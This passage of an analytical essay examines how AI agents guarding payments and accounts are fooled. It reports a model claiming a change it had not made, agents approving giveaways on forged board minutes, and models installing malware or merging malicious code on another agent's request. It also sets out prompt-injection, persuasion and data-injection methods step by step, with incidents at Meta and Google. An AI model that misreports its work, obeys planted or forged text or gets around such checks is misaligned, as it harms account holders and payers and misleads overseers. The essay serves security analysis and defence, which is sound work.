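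Smaller models did worse. Ministral 3B made 58 unauthorized changes in 672 conversations, 45 of them after the user claimed authority, in scenarios it handled correctly without pressure. Ministral 8B refused half of the verified users, and in a fifth of the verified conversations it reported a change it had not made.

These results are encouraging for the larger models, but the task was easy. A separate system had already checked the claim and reported a clear result, and the policy barred the models from trusting anything else. One line of code could apply the same rule. Basta and colleagues also put the verification result in the same message as the user's opening request, and none of their users tried to forge it.

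Telling a model to be sceptical mostly makes it stricter. Basta and colleagues found much the same effect as Hu when they told three models to treat insistence or claimed expertise as a reason to recheck an answer, and to change it only if the check or a sound argument supported the change. When users claimed expertise, the instruction cut how often GPT-6 Luna gave in to those who were wrong from 7 to 1 per cent, but also cut how often it gave in to those who were right from 61 to 32 per cent. Llama's rates fell from 97 to 11 per cent and from 99 to 38 per cent, respectively. Ministral 3B got no better. Only Llama improved at telling right users from wrong ones, partly because it no longer agreed with nearly everyone.

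### Persuasion techniques and forged minutes

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested seven persuasion principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini on agents that browse the web. In copies of sites such as Gmail and Amazon, they planted text urging the agent to click a button or link unrelated to its task. Each text combined one principle with one of five known methods of manipulating language models. Across six models, the agents clicked in 25 per cent of 3,780 runs. GPT-5 was the most resistant, clicking in 13 per cent of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 was the least, at 43 per cent.

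Every principle appeared in 540 runs, which gives these success rates:

| Principle | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Social proof (others have done it) | 172 | 32% |
| Consistency (it fits what you have already done) | 170 | 31% |
| Reciprocity (a favour deserves a return) | 134 | 25% |
| Scarcity (time or supply is running out) | 130 | 24% |
| Authority | 130 | 24% |
| Liking | 113 | 21% |
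| Unity (we belong to the same group) | 99 | 18% |

Every run paired the hidden instructions with a persuasion principle, so we can't tell how much the persuasion added. The agents also weren't deciding whether to grant a request. The ranking is therefore only a rough guide to what might work on a gate, and it varied from model to model.

Two smaller comparisons are more informative. On one email task, Korgul and colleagues tested the same attack texts with a button and with a link. Attacks with the button succeeded 46 to 66 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and those with the link 6 to 9 per cent. An ideal reasoner would treat the two alike, since neither is evidence that the click is legitimate. They also reworded the attacks on two tasks to mention what the user had asked for, changing at most a fifth of the text. Success rose from 3 to 19 per cent on a calendar task and from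 7 to 17 per cent on a food-delivery task. These samples are small, but a dishonest supplier's agent could just as easily tailor its letter to the buyer's policy.

The forged documents that fooled Anthropic's shop-running agents were tailored in this way. In an earlier phase of the project, employees had talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Anthropic then moved to newer models and required Seymour Cash's approval for spending. Particle News' *Anthropic's AI Vending Test Exposes Real-World Weaknesses to Social Engineering* reports that this curbed the giveaways and briefly returned the business to profit. At the Wall Street Journal, reporters got the agent to approve a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. The forged board minutes used there claimed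 that the board had suspended Seymour's right to refuse. Once both agents accepted this, individual price cuts no longer needed a justification.

Anyone with a word processor can produce board minutes, so by Bayes' rule the minutes should have counted for very little. The two agents discussed them before Seymour gave in, but neither had a record of the board's decisions to consult, so the discussion produced no new evidence.

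Claudius could misjudge who had authority even when nobody had forged anything. *Project Vend 2* describes a staff vote on a name for the new chief executive agent, Seymour, which Claudius mistook for an election to the post. Claudius nearly replaced Seymour with an employee before someone stepped in.

### Is discretion itself a handicap?

Economists have studied when it helps to commit to a rule in advance instead of deciding case by case, and under some conditions the commitment gains nothing. So although a fixed rule would leave a petitioner with nobody to persuade, the shop's collapse may not mean that the buyer's mistake was deciding case by case.

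*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) considers a speaker who always wants a yes and a listener who wants to say yes only when the facts justify it. The speaker knows two facts, and the listener can check only one. Suppose the payment gate should pay only if the order is genuine and the goods arrived, but it has time to check only one of these.

No procedure that checks only one of two conditions can avoid mistakes altogether. Suppose one supplier meets both conditions, a second has a genuine order but has delivered nothing, and a third has delivered goods nobody ordered. When the first supplier makes its case, the gate refuses with probability π₀, checks the order with probability π₁ and checks the delivery with probability π₂, and pays if the check succeeds. The gate therefore wrongly refuses the first supplier with probability π₀. By making the same case, the second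 supplier can get paid with probability at least π₁, and the third with probability at least π₂. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, the chances of a mistake across the three suppliers add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle. It holds however clever the listener is, and the gate can escape it only by checking more.

Within that limit, free talk can help the listener decide where to look. In one of their examples, two scores are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the listener should say yes if they add up to at least 1. A listener that ignores the speaker and checks one score will make a mistake at least a quarter of the time. If it asks the speaker to point to a score of at least two-thirds and then checks that score, it makes a mistake a sixth of the time, and no procedure does better. Likewise, the ideal payment gate should give little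 weight to a supplier's claim that the carrier has a delivery record, but the claim is a good reason to ask the carrier.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that some optimal procedure always has a simple form. The speaker states its case, the listener at most tosses a coin to choose its response, and the listener says yes only if the fact it checks matches the speaker's claim. They also prove that the listener needn't commit to this procedure, because the speaker has a best strategy that makes a listener who reasons correctly about what it hears want to follow the procedure anyway.

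Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), in *Evidence Games*, reach a similar conclusion about evidence that a person can show or withhold. Their 2015 working paper gives the example of a professor negotiating a salary with a dean who wants to pay what the professor is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The remaining quarter have bad news and are worth 30. Professors with good news show it and get 90. Those with bad news keep quiet, so the dean pays everyone who shows nothing the average for that group, which is

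(0.50 × 60 + 0.25 × 30) / 0.75 = 50.

The best salary policy the dean could commit to in advance gives the same salaries as deciding afterwards. To get a professor to reveal bad news, the policy would have to pay at least as much for bad news as for silence, but professors with bad news are worth less than those with none.

Hart and colleagues prove this equivalence under several conditions. The evidence is verifiable, so a professor can hide a rejection letter but can't invent an acceptance. Professors want the highest salary they can get, and the dean wants to pay each as close as possible to what they are worth. Professors also slightly prefer telling the whole truth when it pays at least as well as telling part of it. Commitment can help when these conditions fail. In one variation, half the professors have bad news and are worth 30, and the other half have no evidence and are worth 60.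 Those with bad news want a salary close to 50 rather than the highest possible. Without a commitment, the dean has to pay everyone 45. If the dean makes a binding promise to pay 30 for bad news and, say, 71 for silence, professors with bad news will reveal it, because 30 is closer to 50 than 71 is. The promise has to be binding because, once those professors had revealed their bad news, the dean would rather pay the silent ones 60.

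The supplier's agent satisfies the condition about rewards, because every supplier wants its money sooner. A model gate violates other conditions, including the one that nobody can invent evidence, since a supplier's agent can write a false delivery note in seconds. Committing to a fixed rule that pays on any delivery note would be no improvement, because that rule would accept the forgery too.

Both theories also assume that the person deciding draws the right conclusions. Hu's models gave unchecked claims as much weight as checked ones, and most of the models that Basta and colleagues tested gave in to citations they couldn't look up. In both theories, a message can affect the decision only as evidence, but a language model may also follow instructions in the text it reads.

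Some models treat silence very differently from how the theory says they should. The dean pays a silent professor 50 instead of 60 because silence is slightly bad news. A payment gate should be equally wary when a supplier could have pointed to the carrier's record but didn't. A rule that refuses whenever a record is missing at least guards against this silence, but the models in Hu's tests took it as good news when the word "unverified" was missing.

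A fixed rule therefore has an advantage over a model that makes such errors, but discretion doesn't cause them. The theorems compare discretion with the best possible rule, and the buyer's six-line rule may be much worse. A model that received only verified facts and weighed them correctly would lose nothing by having discretion. Five of the seven models came close to that standard when they decided only whether to change an email address and a trusted system supplied the one fact that mattered.

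## Whether the gate knows who is asking

The models in the email-address test relied on a separate system to report who had passed verification. If such a system misidentifies the requester, both a model that follows its policy perfectly and a fixed rule will hand the account to a stranger.

In the two main cases from 2026, a component that already had authority used it on an outsider's behalf. The outsider therefore didn't need to steal a password, which is the familiar way to fool such a system.

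### Hardy's compiler

Hardy named the confused deputy in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, which recalled an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to that directory.

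The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and let it overwrite the bills, even though the user had no permission to touch that file.

Hardy goes through the obvious fixes and finds fault with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any file in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to that directory, and its name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then someone would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. The operating system's rule for opening files had already grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors",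 and each change either loosened the rule and made some safe program unsafe, or tightened it and broke a program that had worked.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to specify which it was using. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and also carry the permission to use it. The compiler would hold its own capability for the statistics file. The user would give it a capability for the output file instead of a name, and could only give one he already had, so typing the name of the billing file would have no effect.

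The buyer's payment gate is in the same position as the compiler. It has authority over the buyer's bank account, and it receives account numbers that the supplier's agent types into a form. Line 2 of the buyer's policy deals with this by comparing the number with the one on file. A design closer to Hardy's would have no account field. The supplier's agent would name only an invoice, and the gate would pay the account already recorded for that supplier.

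But capabilities solve less of the problem here than they did at Tymshare. At Tymshare, the compiler should have used only the user's authority to write the user's output. The supplier's agent has no authority over the buyer's money, so it asks the gate to use the buyer's authority. The buyer can limit what the agent may request, but the agent can still obtain a wrong payment within those limits by falsely claiming that the goods arrived.

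### Meta's support assistant

In December 2025, Meta announced an AI support assistant for people locked out of their Facebook or Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for abusing the assistant began to spread on Telegram on 31 May 2026. Attackers defaced the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and of the Chief Master Sergeant of the U.S. Space Force. They also claimed to have taken short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars.

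A video posted by pro-Iranian hackers showed the method. The attacker used a VPN to make his connection appear to come from the target's home area. He asked for a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant, and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code let him set a new password.

The attacker seems to have passed two checks. The first was on his location, which the assistant apparently used as evidence of who he was, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers to take* (2026). This is weak evidence, because anybody can rent an internet connection in another town. The second was a code confirming that he controlled the new email address. The system did not check whether that address was linked to the account's owner.

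Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, states that the assistant "functioned as intended". Meta blames a bug in separate code that should have checked whether the address the user gave matched the one on the account. When the addresses didn't match, the system sent the stranger a password reset link instead of rejecting the request. Meta switched the assistant off on the day it discovered the problem and cancelled the outstanding links. It then put the affected accounts behind a security check and promised to fix the address comparison before relaunching the assistant.

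A filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March, according to a 404 Media report that Engadget cites. The filing lists 20,225 people as affected, but that number is probably too high. In its letter, Meta calls its Nebraska count an upper bound because some of the people who got in may have been the real owners.

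Reports conflict on whether two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, protected people. Meta wrote in its letter that the attacker could log in only if the account's owner had not turned it on, and the hackers behind the video also said their method failed against accounts that had it. Engadget reported the opposite, citing security researchers. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked as hackers claim Meta only removed* relayed a claim by Jane Manchun Wong, who is known for taking apps apart to find hidden features, that she lost an account protected this way after Meta had declared the issue resolved. Meta's count doesn't resolve the conflict, because in Nebraska it covers only people without two-factor authentication. But the hackers had no obvious reason to understate what they could do, so their agreement with Meta is some evidence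 that two-factor authentication worked.

Press reports mostly blamed the chatbot. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI*, from this week in security, for example, describes hackers tricking the chatbot into complying, then quotes Meta's explanation about the separate code. Both explanations could be true, since the assistant could have accepted a stranger's address and passed it to code that failed to reject it. But Meta has an interest in clearing its AI product, and nobody outside the company has published the evidence to check its explanation.

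Advocates of fixed rules can point out that the missing comparison is equivalent to line 2 in the payment policy, and that no conversation could have got round it if it had been in place. Willison (2026) thought the attack barely counted as prompt injection and concluded that a support bot should not have the power to hand over an account in one step. However, if Meta's account is right, the failure was in ordinary code. A rule protects a gate only if someone has implemented it correctly, and this one was apparently broken for six weeks before Meta noticed.

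Supporters of a model's judgement might reply that nobody had asked the model to judge. A model with access to the account's history could have flagged that the Obama White House account, silent since 2017, suddenly needed a new email address. That is speculation, and the assistant's behaviour gives little support for it. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that such bots are as eager to help and as easy to trick as human support staff.

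Meta describes a divided gate, in which a model handles the conversation and code verifies the facts. One risk of this design is that the people who build each half may assume the other half does the checking. The case illustrates that risk but doesn't refute the design.

Hardy would send reset links only to the address on file and never accept an address from the user. That would have stopped this attack, but it would also have shut out everyone who had lost access to their old email. Meta reportedly built the assistant partly to relink lost addresses. Those people need another way to prove who they are, such as a second factor they registered earlier, and some won't have one.

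### A collaborator account run by an agent

Google publishes the code for its Agent Development Kit, a set of tools for building agents, on GitHub, where anyone can report a problem or submit a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. In June 2026, the maintainers were using agents to help handle these reports and pull requests. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), by a researcher at Pillar Security, showed how an outsider could use one of these agents to start another.

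A triage agent read new pull requests from the public and could label them or comment on them. A second, more powerful agent took its instructions from comments, but a rule allowed it to start only when the comment came from a trusted account, such as a collaborator's. The triage agent posted its comments from an ordinary user account with collaborator status, so if an outsider could get it to post a comment in the right form, the rule would accept that comment.

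Lisichkin tested this in a copy of the project, with an account of his own in place of the bot's. At first the triage model ignored his planted instruction, because its own instructions told it to apply the project's contribution guidelines. He then wrote a pull request that followed the guidelines and made posting the comment look like a routine step in them. The model posted the comment, and the more powerful agent started.

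That agent had no restriction on its built-in tools, so it could run commands on the machine and take an access token from it. The token allowed its holder to edit other people's comments and post reviews in the name of the project's automation, but not to change the code. Lisichkin proposed using these powers to make it look as though a colleague had requested an automated review of a malicious pull request and the review had found no problems. For the attack to work, a human maintainer would then have to believe this and merge the change.

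The rule at this gate worked as written. It checked whether a collaborator's account had posted the comment, and one had. The maintainers were using the account's status as a proxy for whether a trusted person had decided to start the agent. That proxy became unreliable once they gave a collaborator's account to a program that reads text from strangers.

Within days of Lisichkin's discovery, the maintainers added two more agents with the same weakness. One analysed problem reports from the public and could comment from the same collaborator account. The other wrote code to fix a problem when a trusted account posted a certain command, so an outsider could start it by manipulating the first agent into posting that command. The second agent could reach the collaborator account's token and a Google Cloud key, and Lisichkin found several ways past the filter meant to limit the commands it ran.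 He could not establish how much the token allowed, including whether its holder could write directly to the main code.

| 2026 | First report (triage agent) | Second report (code-fixing agent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 June | Lisichkin reports the flaw and Google accepts the report | |
| 5 June | | Lisichkin reports the flaw and Google accepts the report |
| 2 July | | Lisichkin confirms that the two agents' workflows are gone, but notes that the token still has broad powers |
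| 9 July | Google confirms that it has hardened the repository, and declines to pay a reward | |
| 16 July | | Google lowers its estimate of the impact, because code passes through an internal import and review first |
| 21 July | | Google confirms the fix |
| 3 August | Pillar publishes both findings | Google has not yet decided on a reward |

Google gave two reasons for not paying for the first report. A maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious change, since nothing merges automatically after a bot's review. Its reward programme also excludes software supply chain attacks that depend on social engineering (deceiving a person). Google instead credited Lisichkin on its honourable mentions page.

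Google's first reason describes the harm fairly, because another gate stood between the attacker and the code. Lisichkin himself credits human review and similar safeguards with protecting the repository. But the attack would have given the person at that gate forged evidence that the earlier checks had gone well, and people who approve things all day miss a great deal, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

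Pillar calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. The flawed set-up was real, but Lisichkin demonstrated the first chain only in his copy, and he reports no successful attack of this kind on Google's repository. An earlier researcher had already got the live triage agent there to post text he had chosen.

The more powerful agent was itself a model, and it obeyed the triage bot's comment, so this case gives little reason to think that a model guarding it would have rejected the order. A better rule would have helped more. Under provenance rules like those in FORGE, the comment would count as tainted because it depended on an outsider's text, and the gate could refuse to act on it whichever account posted it. Lisichkin advises giving each agent a separate identity with narrow rights and never running one from a human user's account.

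### A forged confirmation

The software Google distributes from the same repository had a different flaw, which an attacker could exploit without persuading a model. Developers who build agents with this software can require confirmation before an agent uses a dangerous tool. The agent pauses, someone confirms, and the software records the confirmation in the session's history and continues. An attacker who could insert events into that history could forge a confirmation, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities.

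According to the entry, the code did not check that the tool belonged to the running agent, that the tool needed confirmation, or that the details in the confirmation matched the agent's original request. Suppose a payment agent had asked to send $400 to the supplier's usual account. Without the third check, a forged confirmation could name $40,000 and another account, and the software would act on the forged details. Tying an approval to one exact action, as line 6 of the buyer's policy does, prevents this unless the attacker can also write to the approval records.

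Google published the flaw on 29 July 2026 with a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and fixed it in version 2.5.0. The attacker needed a way to insert events into the history, which a well-protected system wouldn't offer. But the flaw was in a fixed rule in widely available framework code, and every version before the fix accepted confirmations that nobody had given. Anderson's third requirement, verifiability, applies to code like this as much as to the policy.

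### What a signed credential contains

All of these failures involve weak evidence of who had asked for or approved something, such as a location, an account's status or an entry in a log. Cryptography can supply stronger evidence, and *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this for agents with existing standards. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, and its contributors work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta.

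In this scheme, each agent has a unique identifier and a pair of cryptographic keys. Its software signs messages with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the matching private key produced the signature. The language model must never have access to the private key or other credentials, so that no prompt injection can get it to reveal them.

Because the supplier's agent and the gate belong to different companies, the agent first obtains a signed grant from the supplier's authorization server, a program that issues permissions. It presents the grant to the buyer's authorization server, which issues a token that the gate will accept. For the $40,000 request, the token might contain the following.

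```
Issuer:       the buyer's authorization server
Holder:       the supplier's billing agent, with its public key
Acting for:   the supplier
Audience:     the buyer's payment gate
Scope:        request payment of invoices, up to $50,000
Expiry:       ten minutes from issue
Delegation:   supplier -> finance manager -> billing agent
Signature:    the issuer's, covering everything above
```

Ordinary code at the gate checks the token before anyone considers the invoice.

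1. It verifies the signature with the issuer's public key and confirms that the issuer is one the buyer trusts. If anybody has changed a single character of the token, the signature no longer fits.
2. It confirms that the token is meant for this gate and has not expired or been withdrawn.
3. It confirms that the sender has the holder's private key, by checking a second signature that covers this particular request. A unique number in the signed message lets the gate reject a copy sent later.
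4. It confirms that the scope covers the requested action.
5. It follows the chain of delegation and confirms that nobody passed on more authority than they had.

The third check separates this kind of credential from a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it, like a cinema ticket. Many agents still carry bearer tokens or fixed API keys, which are long passwords that one program uses to call another. *Back to the Future*, an article from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that neither proves identity and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. It also reports that people now commonly give an agent their own password, after which no gate can distinguish the agent from the person.

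The fifth check has a simple form. If S₁ is the set of actions the supplier may request, S₂ the set that it delegated to its finance manager and S₃ the set that the manager delegated to the agent, then the agent's authority is at most

S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃,

the actions that belong to all three. Suppose the supplier may request any payment and change its bank details, the manager may do both for invoices up to $50,000, and the manager has authorized the agent only to request payment. The agent can then request the $40,000 but can't change the account, even if its own token claims otherwise.

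Under the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, when an agent pauses and a user clicks "yes" on its screen, that click alone doesn't authorize anything. An authorization server has to turn the confirmation into a permission that other programs can verify, for instance after sending a prompt to the user's phone. An attacker who could only add entries to a session's history could not forge such a permission.

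### Unfinished standards

The building blocks are mostly mature, but no agreed standard yet describes how to combine them for agents. The IETF's working group on identity for software workloads has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version, but adoption doesn't guarantee approval. The draft doesn't cover how an agent turns a plain-language task into a list of permissions, or prescribe what the policy should be, and both are central to a gate. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), another IETF draft, concentrates on evidence of the user's consent and on authority that passes through several agents.

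NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, NIST (2026) published a concept paper asking how organisations identify and authorize agents, how they keep records that nobody can later disown, and how they limit prompt injection. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a conference session on next steps set for 10 November. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes the work as a potential project whose scope is open. (The NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's new term for AI.)

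The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, also publishes AuthZEN, a specification for the messages a program sends when it asks an outside service whether to allow an action. KAIJU uses this kind of outside check. The foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets one organisation warn another that a credential is no longer safe. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is in the early stages of looking at credentials that tie a consumer's agent to the consumer.

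Payment mandates, the signed records of what a user has agreed to buy, come from separate protocols. Kasselman and colleagues list Google's Agent Payments Protocol in their references but don't specify mandates themselves. A company that wants a gate today therefore has to choose and combine these parts, and two companies that choose differently may not be able to check each other's agents.

### A genuine agent under someone else's control

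Suppose everything in the credential scheme works, and the supplier's billing agent also reads the company's email. An outsider plants an instruction in an email, and the agent obeys it and asks the buyer's gate for the $40,000. The agent's token is genuine and current, the scope covers the request, and the signature comes from the right key, so all five checks pass. Keeping the private key away from the model doesn't help, because the surrounding software signs whatever request the model proposes.

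The credential proves that the supplier's agent sent this request and that nobody altered it on the way, but it can't prove that the goods arrived, that the supplier wants this payment, or that nobody else is influencing the agent.

By Bayes' rule, a valid credential is strong evidence that a requester is not an impostor who lacks the key, but it is no evidence that an agent has not been hijacked, because honest and hijacked agents both always present valid credentials. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, 985 are honest, 10 come from impostors and 5 come from hijacked agents. Before any check, the odds that a request is honest are about 66 to 1, below the 100 to 1 that the buyer needed in the earlier example. The credential check removes the impostors and raises the odds to 197 to 1. But if 970 requests were honest, 10 came from impostors and 20 came from hijacked agents, the odds after the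 check would be only about 48 to 1, even though every remaining request had a valid signature.

If the agent asks for the money to go to a new account, line 2 of the policy blocks the payment. But the outsider could have the agent change the supplier's bank details first. If the buyer accepts such changes from any authenticated supplier agent, the gate will later compare the requested account number with one the outsider supplied, and the two will match. Meta's assistant had a similar weakness, because its users could supply the address that was supposed to prove who they were.

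The limited scope in the example blocks this route because the finance manager never delegated the power to change bank details. The buyer can also confirm any change by calling a telephone number it already had. Both measures work even if nobody detects that the agent has been hijacked.

Short expiry times protect less against a hijacked agent than against a stolen token. A stolen token stops working after ten minutes, but a hijacked agent can request a new one every ten minutes until somebody notices. The supplier can then withdraw the agent's credentials and notify the buyer, and under the IETF draft the buyer must stop honouring any tokens it has stored, but these steps don't recover money already sent.

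The outsider could also leave the account alone and have the agent send an emotional letter about the burst pipe, or one with a hidden instruction for the buyer's model. The emotional letter might instead come from a dishonest employee of the supplier who wants the company paid early. If the buyer's software labels such a letter "from an authenticated supplier" before a model gate reads it, the label is accurate but may do harm by leading the model to trust what the letter says. The coding agent made that mistake when it cited a publisher's signature as a reason to believe a false sentence. The buyer can let code use the credential to decide whose invoices the agent may ask about, and tell the model nothing that makes the letter sound more reliable than an unsigned one.

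## Whether a model can read hostile text without obeying it

If a buyer wants a model to judge the claim about the burst pipe, it has to let the model read the supplier's letter, even if someone else wrote it. Before each decision, the gate's software combines the buyer's policy, the request, the letter and the results of any look-ups in the buyer's records into one long text. Labels and punctuation mark where each part starts and ends, but they are part of the same text, so nothing enforces a boundary between instructions and data. The model usually gives the policy more weight than the letter only because its developer trained it to.

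Line 2 of the buyer's written policy isn't vulnerable to this, because its code never treats the contents of a field as a rule. Other ordinary software can be vulnerable, as in an SQL injection, where someone types punctuation into a web form that makes a database run part of the entry as a command. But only a fixed set of characters has this effect, so programmers can prevent the attack by marking them as plain text.

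### Commands and false records

Developers have made models much better at ignoring commands in the documents they read. Choi, Kim and colleagues argue in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) that this protects only one of the two boundaries an agent needs. The other separates data the system guarantees, such as the sender's name on an email, from data an outsider wrote, such as the email's body.

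Let I be the model's instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A whatever an attacker adds to U. Write M for the model's output. A successful instruction injection has roughly the effect of adding A to the instructions:

M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U).

Choi and colleagues call the other attack agent data injection. It has roughly the effect of adding A to the trusted data:

M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U).

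In the payment example, an instruction injection would be a line in the letter that the model treats as part of the buyer's policy. A data injection would be a passage in the letter that the model mistakes for an entry from the buyer's warehouse. After a data injection, the model could follow the policy perfectly and still pay for goods that never arrived.

This differs from attaching a forged delivery note, which a careful model can discount because the supplier sent it. The model has no reason to discount a passage that it believes came from the buyer's own warehouse. The email-address test described earlier did not test for this, because none of its simulated users tried to imitate the verification result.

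### How a model misreads who is speaking

The attack exploits a difference between how software and models read structure.

1. The gate's software fetches the supplier's message and presents it to the model as a record, with punctuation separating the sender, the date and the body.
2. The attacker learns this layout, for instance by running a copy of the same software.
3. In the body of the message, the attacker writes a passage that resembles the start of another record, from a sender the policy trusts.
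4. The software handles the passage correctly, as text inside the body.
5. The model reads it as a separate record and believes the false sender's name.

Choi and colleagues tried this on six models from late 2025, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They asked the models simple questions about structured data, such as who wrote the first comment. The attack succeeded 31 to 43 per cent of the time on JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, and 33 to 100 per cent on simplified web pages.

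The imitation could work without the right punctuation. With GPT-5.2, every substitute for JSON's punctuation succeeded between 36 and 43 per cent of the time, including characters that no parser would accept. Completeness mattered more, since fragments that didn't form a whole record succeeded only 12 to 20 per cent of the time across the six models.

That is why the remedy for SQL injection fails here. The software in these tests had already marked the attacker's quotation marks as plain text, but the models still treated them as structure. Removing all structural punctuation from outsiders' text cut the attack's success rate on JSON to 3 per cent or less. But links and file paths contain the same characters, and the models' accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81–85 per cent to 68–72 per cent.

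Choi and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on products. In Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and an open-source agent called Nanobrowser, a planted product review made the agent press a purchase button when it meant to open more reviews. In Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, a stranger's comment appeared to come from a project's maintainer, so an agent told to apply the maintainer's fix would run the stranger's command. (In the Google repository case, the comment really did come from a collaborator's account.)

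In the third demonstration, the most worrying for a gate, the description of a proposed code change imitated a record of the agent fetching the code. The same three coding agents took the imitation for code they had already fetched, reviewed the harmless version it contained, and moved to merge the actual, malicious code. A payment gate could likewise mistake a forged record for its own check of the warehouse.

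Most of these agents asked a person for approval first, but this gave little protection. Claude in Chrome told the person only that it wanted to click an element, not which one. The coding agents explained their reasoning, which looked sensible but was based on the false record.

The Hacker News reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have confirmed that the attack is valid. The site found no public report of its use outside research. Woohyuk Choi told the site that his team had not heard of any released or planned fix. OpenAI's Atlas browser resisted the click attack because it labels the parts of a page with random codes that an attacker can't predict.

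### Why filters for commands miss it

Choi and colleagues tested defences on GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, banking and travel. With no added defence, 0.2 per cent of 935 ordinary planted instructions succeeded, compared with 49.1 per cent of 108 data injections.

| Added defence | Successful data injections |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Filter that looks for planted instructions | 50.0% |
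| Second model that reviews each action | 45.4% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% |
| Progent, which enforces written rules in code | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, with its strictest tracking of data | 0% |

The filter flagged 326 of the 935 planted instructions and none of the data injections, which contain no command to detect.

The second model is the closest of these to a model gate. It reads everything the agent has read and decides whether the proposed action fits the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a person, but gave the right reason for only one of those referrals. An agent that applies a false maintainer's fix is doing what its user requested, so a reviewer that accepts the same false record will find nothing wrong. Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive such records, but it would still see a command that seemed to match the request. Choi and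 colleagues tested Claude Code with a person approving commands, so it is unknown how auto mode would have done.

Progent blocked an attack when one of its rules restricted the value the attacker had changed, as the buyer's policy restricts the account number.

CaMeL's strictest setting stopped every attack but completed only 36.5 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5 per cent for the undefended agent. Its normal setting let 23.1 per cent of the attacks through because a bug dropped the "untrusted" label from values the quarantined model had extracted. The random tags interfere less with ordinary tasks, 83.3 per cent of which were completed. They fail mainly when a model processes a whole list, because it may include a false transaction in a total even though the transaction carries the wrong tag.

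### Requests from another agent

Who appears to give a command may also affect whether a model obeys it. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to make 18 models from mid-2025 install malware on a test computer. They delivered the command in a user's message, in a poisoned document, or through a second agent that had read the document. They used six versions of the attack, ran each up to three times, and counted a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded.

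Of the 18 models, all except Llama 4 were vulnerable to the user's message, and five of those 17 ran the malware after recognising it as malicious. Fifteen were vulnerable to the document, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 resisted it. All 18 installed the malware when another agent asked them to.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents, but the experiment doesn't fully isolate trust as the cause. The receiving agent's only job was to carry out the other agent's instructions. The request also arrived as a bare command, without the persuasive text that surrounded it in the document and might have aroused suspicion. And one success in up to 18 runs could mean that a model obeys anywhere from rarely to always.

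The result is still a reason to test a model in the position where it will be used. A model that rejects hostile documents might behave differently at a gate where every request comes from an agent. The tested models are more than a year old, and developers have since trained newer ones heavily against injected commands.

### Twelve defences against an attacker who revises

By October 2025, researchers had published many defences that seemed to solve much of the problem. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues chose 12 of them for *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), most with reported attack success rates near zero. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, others to stop users from talking a model out of its own safety rules. Earlier evaluations of these defences had mostly used fixed collections of known attacks, or general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence being tested.

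Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks. A program repeatedly proposed attack texts, scored how close each came to working, and revised the best ones. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

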